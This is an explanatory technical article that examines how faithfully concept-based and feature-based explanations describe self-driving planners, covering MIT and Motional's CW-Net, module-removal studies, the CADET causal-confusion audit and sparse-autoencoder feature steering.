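Most driving models that base their decisions on named concepts have only processed recorded images, but the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed by researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, has run in a real test car. CW-Net replaces the last layer of an already trained planner, so that the planner chooses a trajectory using only eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". A dashboard shows the safety driver the same concepts.

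Kenny and colleagues first described CW-Net in their 2024 preprint, revised the paper in June 2026 and published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. The user studies changed between versions. The design details and concept scores below come from the 2024 preprint unless another version is named.

CW-Net's design ensures that the planner picks its trajectory from the concept values. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, makes a broader claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. He writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and CW-Net can identify that concept. But in one of the road tests, the braking didn't come from the planner.

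### Replacing the planner's last layer

The original planner, a modified version of a system called DriveIRL, scores many possible trajectories and picks the one with the highest score. A hand-designed generator proposes 143 smooth trajectories towards points along the route, and the network that encodes the scene adds three more, for a total of 146. Another network combines each trajectory with the scene to produce a list of numbers, zᵢ for trajectory i. The last layer, R, converts the list into a score:

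rᵢ = R(zᵢ).

CW-Net freezes everything before R, so those parts stay exactly as the original training left them. It replaces R with two small networks. A classifier, C, converts zᵢ into concept values, and a new reward layer, R′, computes the score from those values alone:

ĉᵢ = C(zᵢ), r′ᵢ = R′(ĉᵢ).

The result is a concept bottleneck model that computes a separate set of concept values for each of the 146 trajectories.

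The researchers used two sets of concepts:

- **Eight concepts:** left, right, straight, slow, stopped, approaching stopped vehicle, intersection, and close (within 3 metres of another vehicle).
- **Ten concepts:** slow, stopped, fast, stop sign, traffic light, intersection, pedestrian, following another vehicle, bike, and pick-up and drop-off zone.

C and R′ learn together by minimising the average of two losses:

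L = ½(L_concept + L_trajectory).

The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from human-readable annotations:

L_concept = (1/2k) Σᵢ [ (1/M₁) Σⱼ CCE(cᵢⱼ, ĉᵢⱼ) + (1/M₂) Σₗ BCE(cᵢₗ, ĉᵢₗ) ].

Here k is the number of trajectories, c is the annotation and ĉ is the prediction. CCE (categorical cross-entropy) applies to M₁ groups of concepts in which only one can be true, such as left, right and straight. BCE (binary cross-entropy) applies to M₂ separate yes-or-no concepts. Both losses are the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The eight-concept version has two groups, for steering and speed, and three yes-or-no concepts. The ten-concept version treats every concept as yes-or-no.

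The trajectory loss is also a cross-entropy. In the usual form, if the original planner chose trajectory m,

L_trajectory = −log( exp(r′ₘ) / Σᵢ exp(r′ᵢ) ).

The researchers modified the losses to give more weight to examples on which the network performs poorly, because some concepts and trajectories are much rarer than others.

CW-Net therefore learns to copy the original planner's choices, including the bad ones. This suits a tool meant to explain the planner, because a wrapper that corrected the planner's mistakes would hide them.

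The eight-concept version used 500,000 driving examples and the ten-concept version used 3 million. Pairing each example with 141 additional trajectories produced 70.5 million and 423 million training items, respectively. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million examples for the published version.

### It drives like the original, with imprecise concepts

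Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner on nuPlan, a large collection of driving scenes for testing planners. When following a lane or slowing from high speed, the original planner covered more than 93 per cent of the distance a human driver did and avoided collisions in more than 90 per cent of runs. When starting from a stop, it covered 74 per cent of the distance and avoided collisions in only 81 per cent of runs. CW-Net's results differed from the original's by less than 0.01 on average. Tomov reports a difference of under 1 per cent in a comparison with leading driving algorithms.

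Adding the concepts therefore reduced performance very little. But the planner being copied was not good, at least when pulling away. Tomov describes it as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

The concepts were much less accurate than the driving. On examples held back from training, the averages across both concept sets were:

| Measure | Average | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.54 | share of all answers that were right |
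| Precision | 0.23 | share of "present" answers that were right |
| Recall | 0.77 | share of truly present concepts that the classifier found |
| F1 | 0.31 | combined score for precision and recall |

With precision at 0.23, false alarms outnumber correct detections by more than three to one. If these averages described a single concept, it would be present in about 16 per cent of examples, and a classifier that always output "absent" would be right 84 per cent of the time. F1 scores also varied widely between concepts, with 0.82 for "slow" and a score that rounded to zero for "bike".

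MIT News describes the published version's explanations as accurate. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* is more cautious, noting that validation results in the *Nature* supplement show errors in classifying concepts.

### Parked cars: a display the planner didn't use

In one road test, the car stopped unexpectedly near parked cars. This test used a different arrangement, in which the original planner drove the car and a concept classifier running alongside it produced the dashboard readings. Both took the same internal values zᵢ as input, but the planner never received the classifier's output.

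The preprint acknowledges that this version may be less faithful because the planner doesn't use the concepts to rank trajectories. It adds that such explanations are often faithful anyway, but the work it cites is about methods that estimate how a model's output depends on its inputs, which a parallel classifier doesn't do.

The concepts are also poorly suited to explaining this stop. A car standing next to parked vehicles is probably within 3 metres of one, so "close" would be a correct label whether or not closeness caused the stop. The researchers also found that the network was strongly biased towards predicting "close" in road tests. A high reading for "close" would therefore have made closeness a reasonable first guess about the cause, but would have been weak evidence for it.

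### The cone that wasn't the cause

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The dashboard instead showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's explanation because it changed the suspected cause and left the rest of the scene much the same. The car kept stopping, so the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. But this result doesn't confirm the dashboard's explanation, because the car would also have kept stopping if the cause had been a map error or a fault in the planned route.

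Tomov says that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. Another possible explanation is the proposed trajectory. The preprint reports higher readings for "approaching stopped vehicle" on a large test track than in a car park, and attributes them to problems with the trajectory generator. The classifier reads a combination of the scene and a proposed trajectory, so an odd trajectory could produce a high reading on an empty road. In training, trajectories that slowed to a halt would often have had a stopped vehicle in front of them, so the concept may have responded partly to the shape of the manoeuvre. If so, the label would describe what the car was about to do more than anything it had detected.

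A direct test would be to hold "approaching stopped vehicle" at a low value for every trajectory and see whether the car drove on. Tomov doesn't describe such a test, but he says the explanation helped the researchers predict the behaviour and eventually fix it. Knowing what they changed would help identify the cause, because a repair to the trajectory generator would suggest a different cause from a repair to the training data.

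### The cyclist and the backup brake

CW-Net was also running when the Motional car stopped for a cyclist. The car's planner had no inputs for cyclists, and the backup safety layer did the braking. The "Close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1 per cent, and the driver became wary of it. The researchers found the full cause only later, when they analysed the test.

Tomov says that the car was properly detecting the cyclist in this test, and The Rundown explains that the planner could not take in cyclist inputs. The MIT News account, which says the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", could be misread as describing a perception failure.

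The test also contradicts Tomov's general statement about braking, because the car braked without any concept in CW-Net triggering it. CW-Net can explain which trajectory the planner chose, but when another system overrides that trajectory, the explanation describes something the car didn't do. The explanation was still useful here because the overridden trajectory was the problem. A dashboard or crash log, though, would need to show the concepts next to a record of which system was controlling the brakes.

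It is also unclear whether the perception system's "cyclist" label had any effect. The backup system may have used it, or may have braked for any object at that distance. Replaying the test with the label changed to "unknown" would show which.

The classifier almost never identified bikes correctly, even in the validation data, so the reading would probably have been about as low on an empty road. The low reading therefore didn't indicate that the planner had missed this cyclist. The reading should have risen near a cyclist and didn't, but a driver would have to know the cyclist was there to notice.

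### Which concept made the difference?

CW-Net still improves on a parallel display when its own planner is driving. R′ receives only the concept values, so two trajectories with identical values must get identical scores. If the planner scores one trajectory higher than another, some difference in their concept values caused it.

The concept with the highest reading is not necessarily the one responsible for the planner's decision. In this invented example, R′ is a weighted sum and the planner chooses between driving on and stopping.

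| Concept | Value if driving on | Value if stopping | Weight | Effect on the score for stopping, relative to driving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intersection | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2 | 0 |
| close | 0.80 | 0.82 | −1 | −0.02 |
| approaching stopped vehicle | 0.30 | 0.45 | 4 | +0.60 |

Stopping beats driving on by 0.58. The "intersection" concept has the same value for both trajectories, so it cannot affect this choice, although a dashboard would show it at 97 per cent and a passenger might conclude that the car stopped for the intersection. The choice depends on "approaching stopped vehicle", the concept with the lowest reading. If a tester sets that concept to 0.30 for both trajectories, driving on wins by 0.02.

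The real R′ is a neural network and can combine concepts in more complicated ways, so the concept values alone are an even poorer guide to what mattered. To identify the concept that triggered the braking, as Tomov says CW-Net can, the display would have to show both each concept's value and how much it contributed to the choice.

### Can ten concepts choose among 146 trajectories?

The concepts are few and often wrong, yet a planner that takes only those concepts as input drives almost exactly like the original. This is another reason to doubt that the names on the dashboard fully describe what the planner uses. The concept values may be carrying extra information about the trajectories, a problem called leakage.

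If every concept value were a correct zero or one, the many concepts that describe the scene, such as whether there is an intersection, would be the same for all 146 trajectories. Only the speed and steering concepts could differ between trajectories. The eight-concept version has three steering labels and two speed labels, for six combinations. The ten-concept version has three speed labels and no steering labels.

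| Version | Combinations that could differ within one scene | Trajectories sharing the most common combination |
|---|---|---|
| Eight concepts | 6 | at least 25 of 146 |
| Ten concepts | 3 | at least 49 of 146 |

All trajectories that shared a combination would get the same score, so the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. For example, a trajectory that keeps to the middle of the lane and one that drifts half a metre towards the kerb might both be "fast". If the planner reliably prefers the first, at least one of their concept values must differ. The planner might be keeping the car in the middle of the lane by using a small difference in the "traffic light" value, such as 0.61 for one trajectory and 0.64 for the other, even though both pass the same light.

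The training method allows this because it trains C and R′ together. The bird models that leaked the most were also trained this way, but CW-Net's training puts much more weight on the concepts than theirs did.

The argument has gaps. A few scene concepts could differ between trajectories, since one path might pass within 3 metres of a parked car while another does not. Even if all three scene concepts in the eight-concept version could vary freely, they would allow only 48 combinations, so some trajectories would still share a score. The ten-concept version would have up to 384 combinations, enough in principle to give each trajectory its own score, though a path can't change whether there is a stop sign nearby.

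A more serious objection is that the exact choice of trajectory may not matter much. The generator aims all 143 of its trajectories at points along the route, and many may be nearly identical. The published comparison also measures average driving performance, so CW-Net could often pick a different trajectory from the original and still score about the same. Choosing a rough speed might then account for much of the result. It seems unlikely to account for all of it, because the classifier gets the concepts wrong so often, but that is a judgement.

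The preprint reports a simulation with a check of concept accuracy, tests on the car, and a user study, none of which measured leakage. Neither Tomov nor MIT News mentions a leakage test for the *Nature* version. One simple test would be to round every concept value to zero or one, retrain R′ on the rounded values and measure the driving again. If performance held up, the driving would depend mostly on the named concepts. Another would be to train CW-Net with randomly shuffled concept annotations. If it still drove like the original, accurate driving would not be evidence that the concepts meant anything.

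### What a wrong concept can tell an engineer

Kenny and colleagues answer the complaint about accuracy by arguing that a badly predicted concept is useful because it shows what the planner has failed to learn. If the classifier can't separate red lights from green ones using the planner's internal values, then the planner probably can't either, which would explain why the car fails to stop. For the purpose of explanation, they write, poor separation "would never be an issue". They also expect better-trained planners to separate concepts more cleanly.

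The cyclist test supports this reply. The "bike" concept failed, which correctly indicated that the planner received no information about cyclists. Without that information, no classifier reading the planner's internal values could have identified cyclists reliably.

But "never" is too strong, because a concept can fail for reasons unrelated to the planner. The training set may contain too few examples, or the annotations may be wrong. Training on the trajectory loss may also have changed what the concept detects, so that it no longer matches its name. In the cyclist test, the researchers could settle this by checking the planner's inputs. Without that check, a near-zero reading for "bike" could equally mean that the planner handles cyclists well but the classifier never learned to identify them.

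The reply also treats the original planner and CW-Net as the same system. When CW-Net is driving, R′ acts on the classifier's mistakes, so a false "close" can slow the car down. The original planner never computes that concept and may have handled the same scene differently. A concept reading can therefore be faithful to CW-Net and still mislead an engineer who wants to know about the original planner.

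Kenny and colleagues suspect that the bias towards "close" and "stopped" explains why the car generally drove slowly in their tests, but say that confirming this would take a long validation process. CW-Net makes part of that process easy, because an engineer could hold "close" at a low value, preferably in simulation first, and see whether the planner chose faster trajectories.

### Did the explanations help people?

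For the 2024 preprint, the researchers recruited 120 people online and showed them videos of the three stops. The study compared an explanation based on CW-Net's concepts with a sentence stating that the car had learned to drive from human demonstrations. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the safety driver's original, mistaken explanation. The researchers did not ask about the correct explanation because the concept display nearly revealed it.

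That precaution is sensible, but it makes the study a limited test. Someone may no longer believe that the cone made the car stop and still not understand what did. The comparison sentence also contained no information about the particular event, so a sentence with almost any relevant detail might have done better.

The *Nature* version has different studies. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another analysed data from 99 participants and compared the concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. That is a much fairer comparison, since speed and steering also help people predict what a car will do next. The researchers reported that the concepts improved people's predictions, including during surprising events.

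The recordings for the 99-person study were made on public roads in Las Vegas while a person drove the car. The concepts may have influenced CW-Net's own plans, but they did not cause the car's movements in those recordings. Tomov's description of CW-Net being deployed on public roads could give the impression that it was controlling the car there.

As with Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined display, better predictions don't show that the explanations are faithful. A parallel classifier could also improve predictions if its concepts tended to appear just before the car braked.

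The researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner, according to The Rundown. They also say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. In the cyclist test, the car approached and stopped repeatedly, so the driver had several chances to notice that the reading stayed low. A driver who meets a cyclist once, at city speed, may have about five seconds to look at the road, read the dashboard and decide whether to brake.

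## End-to-end planners: removing detected objects and steering internal features

CW-Net restricts a planner to named concepts, but most end-to-end planners have no such restriction. An end-to-end system can display a box labelled "cyclist" while its planner uses the internal values behind the box. To find out what planners depend on, researchers remove a detected object, a whole perception module or a single feature inside the network, and measure what changes. The results suggest that planners respond mostly to relevant objects but sometimes to irrelevant ones. The usual test scores are poor at revealing either kind of response.

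### One query, two uses

UniAD (2023), VAD (2023) and SparseDrive (2024) are research planners that represent a scene with queries, which are lists of numbers that the network learns to fill in. An object query starts as the same list in every scene. The network then updates it with information from the camera images until it describes one object, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, set out the steps for a planner similar to VAD. A small network, D, converts each finished query into a position, size, heading and speed, which a display can draw as a box. The query itself goes on to the part of the network that plans the trajectory. Write qᵢ for the query of object i, e for the car's own motion and P for the planner. In simplified form,

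box and class of object i = D(qᵢ)

trajectory = P(q₁, q₂, …, e).

Changing the displayed class from "cyclist" to "unknown" leaves every input to P the same, so the trajectory stays the same too, as in Koh and colleagues' c ← x → y. But the query may still encode that the object is a cyclist, and the planner may use that information. Editing the display tests only whether the displayed value affects the plan.

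Sometimes a displayed value does affect the plan indirectly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *CADET* that SparseDrive's planner considers only the 50 detections with the highest confidence. Lowering the confidence of the cyclist detection far enough could therefore remove its query from the planner's input, but renaming it at the same confidence would have no effect. UniAD adjusts its trajectory when its occupancy module, which forecasts the space that other road users will fill, predicts a possible collision. Huang and colleagues' own planner uses the decoded positions of lane centrelines to select which lanes' internal values it receives. A tester needs to check the software for such connections before concluding that an output is only for display.

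### Why removing perception barely changes the usual scores

The most common test of these planners is open-loop, meaning that software compares each plan with what a human driver did in a recording. The main score, L2 error, is the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions over the next few seconds. According to a summary by Guo and colleagues, the 2024 paper *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by Li and colleagues found that removing the perception input barely changed the usual scores. "Ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and similar values.

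A comparison in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) suggests the same. It uses nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives, and gives every planner the ego status.

| Planner | Perception tasks trained on annotations | L2 error | Plans that collide | Plans that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | detection, tracking, map, motion, occupancy | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
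| VAD | detection, map, motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| BEV-Planner | none | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |

BEV-Planner has no annotated perception tasks, yet it matches the other planners on the two standard scores. It does worse only at staying on the road, which those scores don't measure.

One reason is that most of the recorded driving is easy. The command is to go straight in 5,309 of the 6,019 nuScenes test samples (88 per cent), and a planner can often do well by continuing the car's current motion. Averaging also hides rare failures. Suppose a planner holds its speed where the human driver braked at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian. After three seconds, its planned position is 13.5 metres ahead of the human driver's. If this happens in one frame in 200, it adds less than 7 centimetres to the average error at three seconds.

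The 2024 paper also tested the effect of adding a 3D detection output to its planner, which had none. This raised the L2 error from 0.90 to 0.93 metres and the collision rate from 0.19 to 0.25 per cent. But training the planner to perceive objects greatly reduced its error. A version trained only to imitate recorded trajectories had an error of 3.18 metres, which fell to 1.00 metre when it was also trained to predict which directions contained objects.

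In *MAP*, Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) masked the output of one module at a time in UniV2X, a planner that combines the car's cameras with roadside sensors.

| Output masked | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.46 m | 0.34% |
| tracking | 3.43 m | 0.74% |
| map | 3.46 m | 0.44% |
| motion forecasts | 3.43 m | 0.74% |

Yin and colleagues describe the losses as marginal and suspect that the planner fails to make good use of its modules. That fits the L2 errors, but the collision rate more than doubled without tracking or motion forecasts. The reported rates move in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, which implies roughly 675 test frames, so collisions 4.5 seconds ahead probably rose only from four to seven or eight. L2 error and collision rate also diverge for the MAP planner itself, which leaves out tracking, motion and occupancy modules. Its plans were closer to the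 recordings than UniV2X's, at 2.48 metres, but collided more often, at 0.94 per cent.

### When the plan moves the car

In open-loop testing, a bad plan doesn't change the next frame, which comes from a recording. In closed-loop testing, the simulated car follows the plan, so a small error can put it in a situation the planner has never encountered, and other vehicles may react to the car's movements.

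*Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes modules from UniAD and VAD and tests the resulting planners on 220 short simulated routes. The driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. Unlike in most such tests, the simulated world keeps moving while the planner computes.

| Removed from UniAD | Driving score |
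|---|---|
| nothing | 30.7 |
| motion forecasts | 28.8 |
| road segmentation | 32.2 |
| occupancy | 35.9 |
| motion forecasts and segmentation | 26.9 |
| occupancy and segmentation | 34.3 |
| occupancy and motion forecasts | 17.2 |
| all three | 16.8 |

VAD's score fell by about a third without its map module and by 38 per cent without its motion forecasts. Removing motion forecasts from UniAD lowered its score by only two points if the occupancy module was still present, but by more than half if the occupancy module had already been removed. Both modules predict where other road users will be, so each can probably substitute for the other. Like planner C, which braked for either a label or a short distance, UniAD can appear not to need something because a substitute is present.

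Removing only the occupancy module improved the driving. Ji and colleagues attribute this to delay. Each time the module predicted a collision, it triggered the adjustment step, which took more than 150 milliseconds, just when the car had something in front of it. UniAD was already producing only 2.3 plans a second, so a car at 10 m/s travelled over 4 metres between plans. With its timing fixed at three plans a second, the complete UniAD scored 35.6, almost the same as the version without occupancy. Delay could therefore account for the whole improvement, and the occupancy forecasts may have been useful.

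A matched control would help here. This comparison run would make a change in the same place without using the module's content. For example, the tester could blank the occupancy forecasts but keep the delays they would have caused. Ji and colleagues also gave UniAD's planner direct connections to the map, tracking and occupancy queries, so their results may not hold for the original design. They also found that the driving score did not reflect the importance of road segmentation. Without it, the score rose slightly, but the car collided more often, and 55 per cent of those collisions were with fixed structures.

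### Causal confusion

Hiding information can also help when the planner was using it badly. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that uses a top-down grid of the scene, then hid the outer fifth of the grid on each side without retraining. The driving score rose from 66.9 to 71.8, while the open-loop error stayed at 1.45 metres. When they also trained the planner on a coarser grid, the score reached 82.6.

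Holtz and colleagues suggest that the planner had memorised landmarks from its training routes and based its actions on them. Their maps of the planner's attention show sharp peaks in distant or hidden places. Such maps are weak evidence by themselves, but the improvement from hiding those regions supports the explanation.

Researchers call this causal confusion, which occurs when a planner that learns by imitation treats something that accompanied the expert's action in the data as the reason for that action. According to Guo and colleagues, De Haan and colleagues described it in 2019 using the example of a brake-indicator light. The light comes on because the driver is braking, so a network whose input includes the light learns to brake when it is on. Giving the network more information can therefore make it drive worse. Ego status can mislead a planner in a similar way. A car that is already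 slowing usually keeps slowing, so a planner can match the human driver near a cyclist without using any information about the cyclist.

Some developers randomly hide the car's past motion during training so that the planner can't rely on it. Huang and colleagues argue that the recorded trajectories are also part of the problem, because human drivers drift within the lane for reasons the cameras don't record. They replaced much of the human path with lane centrelines the network had detected, and penalised plans that overlapped the predicted positions of other road users. Their planner completed 48.6 per cent of simulated routes successfully, far more than the same network did when trained by imitation alone.

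### The CADET audit

These remedies require retraining. CADET, the method in Guo and colleagues' paper, looks for causal confusion in a planner that has already been trained. It removes one object's query at a time, recomputes the plan, and checks whether an object whose removal changed the plan could physically have mattered.

The reliance on object i is the distance between the plan with its query and the plan without it:

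rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f₋ᵢ(Q, e)‖.

Here f is the planner, Q is the full set of queries and f₋ᵢ is the same planner with query i replaced by a blank. Dividing each reliance by the largest in the scene gives an influence Iᵢ between 0 and 1.

High influence may be entirely proper, so CADET also computes a physics prior, an estimate from 0 to 1 of whether the object could affect the car:

ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ.

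The detection confidence is cᵢ. Path relevance, πᵢ, measures how much the object, or its forecast movement, overlaps the car's intended corridor. Urgency, τᵢ, rises as the time to collision shrinks, and ωᵢ is a class weight that is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The cyclist 30 metres ahead is detected with a confidence of 0.90, fully overlaps the corridor and, for simplicity, has a weight of 1, so the cyclist's prior is 0.90 × 1 × 1 = 0.90. A mailbox well off the road has no overlap and no urgency, so its prior is 0 however confidently the software detects it.

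The combined score is high when the planner relies on something that the prior rules out:

PCRᵢ = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ).

The last factor raises the score if the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain. A single-frame audit can't measure that variation, so it uses a factor of 1. CADET flags any object that scores above 0.5. To avoid flagging plausible causes, it sets the score to zero if ρ is 0.6 or more.

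Average values from Guo and colleagues' own benchmark show the calculation for two objects:

| Object | Influence, I | Prior, ρ | I × (1 − ρ) | Final score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0 | no |
| Mailbox beside the road | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.79 | yes |

An audit that looked only at influence would flag both, and would rank the vehicle as nearly as suspicious as the mailbox.

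The benchmark contains 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two planted faults. The planner brakes for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunny weather. Because the researchers planted the faults, they knew which objects each method should flag.

| What the method uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| influence and physics prior (CADET) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
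| physics prior only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| variation between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The physics prior alone flags every harmless tree. A test for variation between conditions misses the mailboxes, because the planner brakes for them in all weather. It also wrongly flags pedestrians, because the planner appropriately drives more cautiously around them at night.

This test favours CADET because the planted faults mostly involve stationary roadside objects, which the prior treats as irrelevant. When the researchers made the planner rely only weakly on the faults, CADET's F1 fell to 0.61, which was still the best of the methods.

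### What the audit found in SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 object queries. Removing an object with a prior of at least 0.6 changed the plan by 4.6 per cent on average, about 9.5 times the 0.5 per cent change for objects with a prior below 0.2. SparseDrive therefore relied much more on objects that could matter.

In individual frames, though, an irrelevant object could change the plan as much as a relevant one. The most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8 per cent on average. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each frame had, on average, about 40 irrelevant objects and fewer than one relevant object, and the largest of 40 effects will usually be well above the typical one. The effect on the plan in that frame is still real, and someone investigating a single crash would care more about that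 frame than about the average across frames.

The irrelevant objects may also matter more together than separately. When all of them were removed at once, Guo and colleagues' stability index was 0.887, where 1 means the plan did not move. If the index uses the same scale as the single removals, the plan moved by about 11 per cent, more than twice the effect of removing one relevant object. Because CADET examines queries one at a time, it can miss cases where the planner depends slightly on each of many queries, as the researchers acknowledge.

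Blanking the flagged objects, 1.6 per frame on average, raised the stability index only to 0.896. The average L2 error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from zero to 0.08 per cent. Guo and colleagues take the change of under 0.1 metres as evidence that L2 error doesn't reflect what a planner relies on. They are probably right, but the evidence is weak because the blanking hardly moved the trajectory, so no measure of distance could have changed much. The experiment by Holtz and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the driving improved noticeably while the open-loop error stayed the same.

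### A faint pedestrian and a school bus

CADET's prior depends on the perception software, so perception errors can make its results wrong. An undetected pedestrian has no query to remove, but a low-confidence detection may lead to a worse error. Suppose the software detects a pedestrian in the car's path with a confidence of only 0.3. With a class weight of 1.2, the prior is 0.36, too low for protection. If the planner rightly relies on this pedestrian, with an influence of 0.9, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.58, and CADET flags them. Blanking the flagged queries would then delete the pedestrian from the planner's input. The planner never receives the class label as a word, but the label affects the score through the class weight, so a misclassification could change CADET's result without changing the plan.

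The prior also covers only physical interference. A school bus stopped in the opposite lane is stationary and outside the car's corridor, so its prior is close to zero, yet the car may be legally required to stop for it. A row of vehicles braking in the next lane may be good evidence of a pedestrian hidden from the cameras. Slowing in response would be sensible, but CADET could flag it as a fault.

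Guo and colleagues removed an object from SparseDrive by setting the internal values of its query to zero. SparseDrive's training may never have included such a query, so some of the measured change could come from the unusual input rather than the object's absence. Blanking the queries of irrelevant objects barely changed the plan on average, which suggests that the blank itself has little effect, but this is weaker evidence for queries that receive a lot of the planner's attention. Replacing the query with one from a similar scene without the object would be a useful check. The researchers also cleared the planner's memory before each frame, so the plans were not quite those that SparseDrive would make while driving.

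Removing a query deletes the object's position, speed and size along with its class. If the planner relies heavily on a cyclist's query, it therefore used information about the cyclist, but it might have produced the same plan for a different class of object with the same position, speed and size. Testing whether the class matters would require finding the part of the query that encodes "cyclist" and changing only that.

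### Finding features and naming them afterwards

Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for such parts. They are small networks that rewrite a planner's internal values as a short list of active features. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied them to a planner that uses one front camera and has no labelled perception outputs. Just before it proposes trajectories, this planner summarises the scene, its route and its recent motion in a single query of 384 numbers, x. The autoencoder computes

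z = ReLU(TopK(Wx)), x̂ = Vz,

where W and V are tables of learned weights. TopK keeps the 24 largest of 384 feature values and sets the rest to zero, ReLU removes any negative values, and V rebuilds the query from what remains. Training makes the rebuilt query x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something that recurs across scenes.

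The autoencoder learns its features without human labels, and people name them afterwards, usually by viewing the scenes in which each feature is most active. CW-Net instead starts with the names. A name given afterwards is a guess about what those scenes have in common. A feature that is most active at red lights may be responding to the lights, to stationary cars ahead or to the vehicle's own low speed.

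In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, features that tended to be active together formed four groups: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The groups identified the intended route correctly in 98.3 per cent of scenes, but the planner receives that route as an input, which makes the result less impressive. To measure how much the features depended on the camera image, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with every combination of three routes and two recent speeds. Route and speed alone explained 67 per cent of the variation in the features. The image alone explained 14 per cent, and its interaction with the other inputs explained about 18 per cent.

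In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate trajectories separately for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other goals. They scored autoencoders by using probes to test whether the car's speed, acceleration and driving command could be read from the features. They deducted points if a probe could also identify which recording a scene came from, since a feature specific to one street isn't a driving concept. The autoencoder they chose scored 0.91 out of 1, but a planner doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can read.

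In the paper's example, a feature that responds to yellow road markings at left turns was highly active in a scene where the car could have turned left. But the feature counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight. A dashboard showing the most active features would have listed the left-turn markings, and a passenger might have expected a turn.

Motzkus and Bernhard also found signs of causal confusion. Features that respond to a car ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because a close car ahead often means a queue at a junction. In another planner, iPad, removing the rear camera changed none of the features. A crash investigator could therefore see a vehicle plainly in the rear camera's footage even though that camera had no effect on the plan.

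### Steering the plan with a feature

Once a feature has a name, a researcher can steer it by raising or lowering its value, rebuilding the query and running the rest of the planner. For each feature, Gagvani and colleagues took the 64 scenes in which it was most active and raised its value further in steps. Raising the best feature for braking increased the planned braking in all 64 scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average at the highest setting. Raising other features reliably moved the car sideways.

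To connect features with things on the road, the researchers used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, while keeping the car's recent motion and route the same. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to stopping. This is good evidence that the planner responds to the image, though the edits sometimes changed more than intended. In one failed case, the editor warped the scene and deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign.

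Gagvani and colleagues then compared how strongly each edit changed a feature with how much raising that feature changed the braking. If the planner stops at red lights through these features, the two should be correlated. They had the same direction 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.172, which accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation. A feature's response to a red light was therefore a poor guide to its effect on braking. The researchers call the alignment consistently positive but acknowledge that some features that respond to a visible change do not affect braking cleanly.

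### A feature that can move the plan and one that does

Steering can show that a feature is able to change the plan, but not that it normally does. In a hypothetical example, each unit of a feature adds 0.5 m/s² of braking. When a light turns red, the feature rises from 2.0 to 2.2 and the car brakes at 3 m/s². The feature's increase contributes only 0.1 m/s² of that, and the rest comes through other parts of the network. A researcher who raises the feature by 6 units on an empty road will produce the full 3 m/s² and may wrongly conclude that this feature makes the car stop at red lights.

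The steering experiments are open to this mistake because they raised each feature in the scenes where it was already strongest. At the higher settings, the feature's value may have exceeded any it reaches in real driving.

Motzkus and Bernhard set three features in GTRS to zero in ordinary scenes, which comes closer to measuring each feature's normal contribution. They chose one because it lowered several of the planner's scores at once, and the other two because they were closely related to it.

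| Measure (higher is better) | Features left alone | Three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

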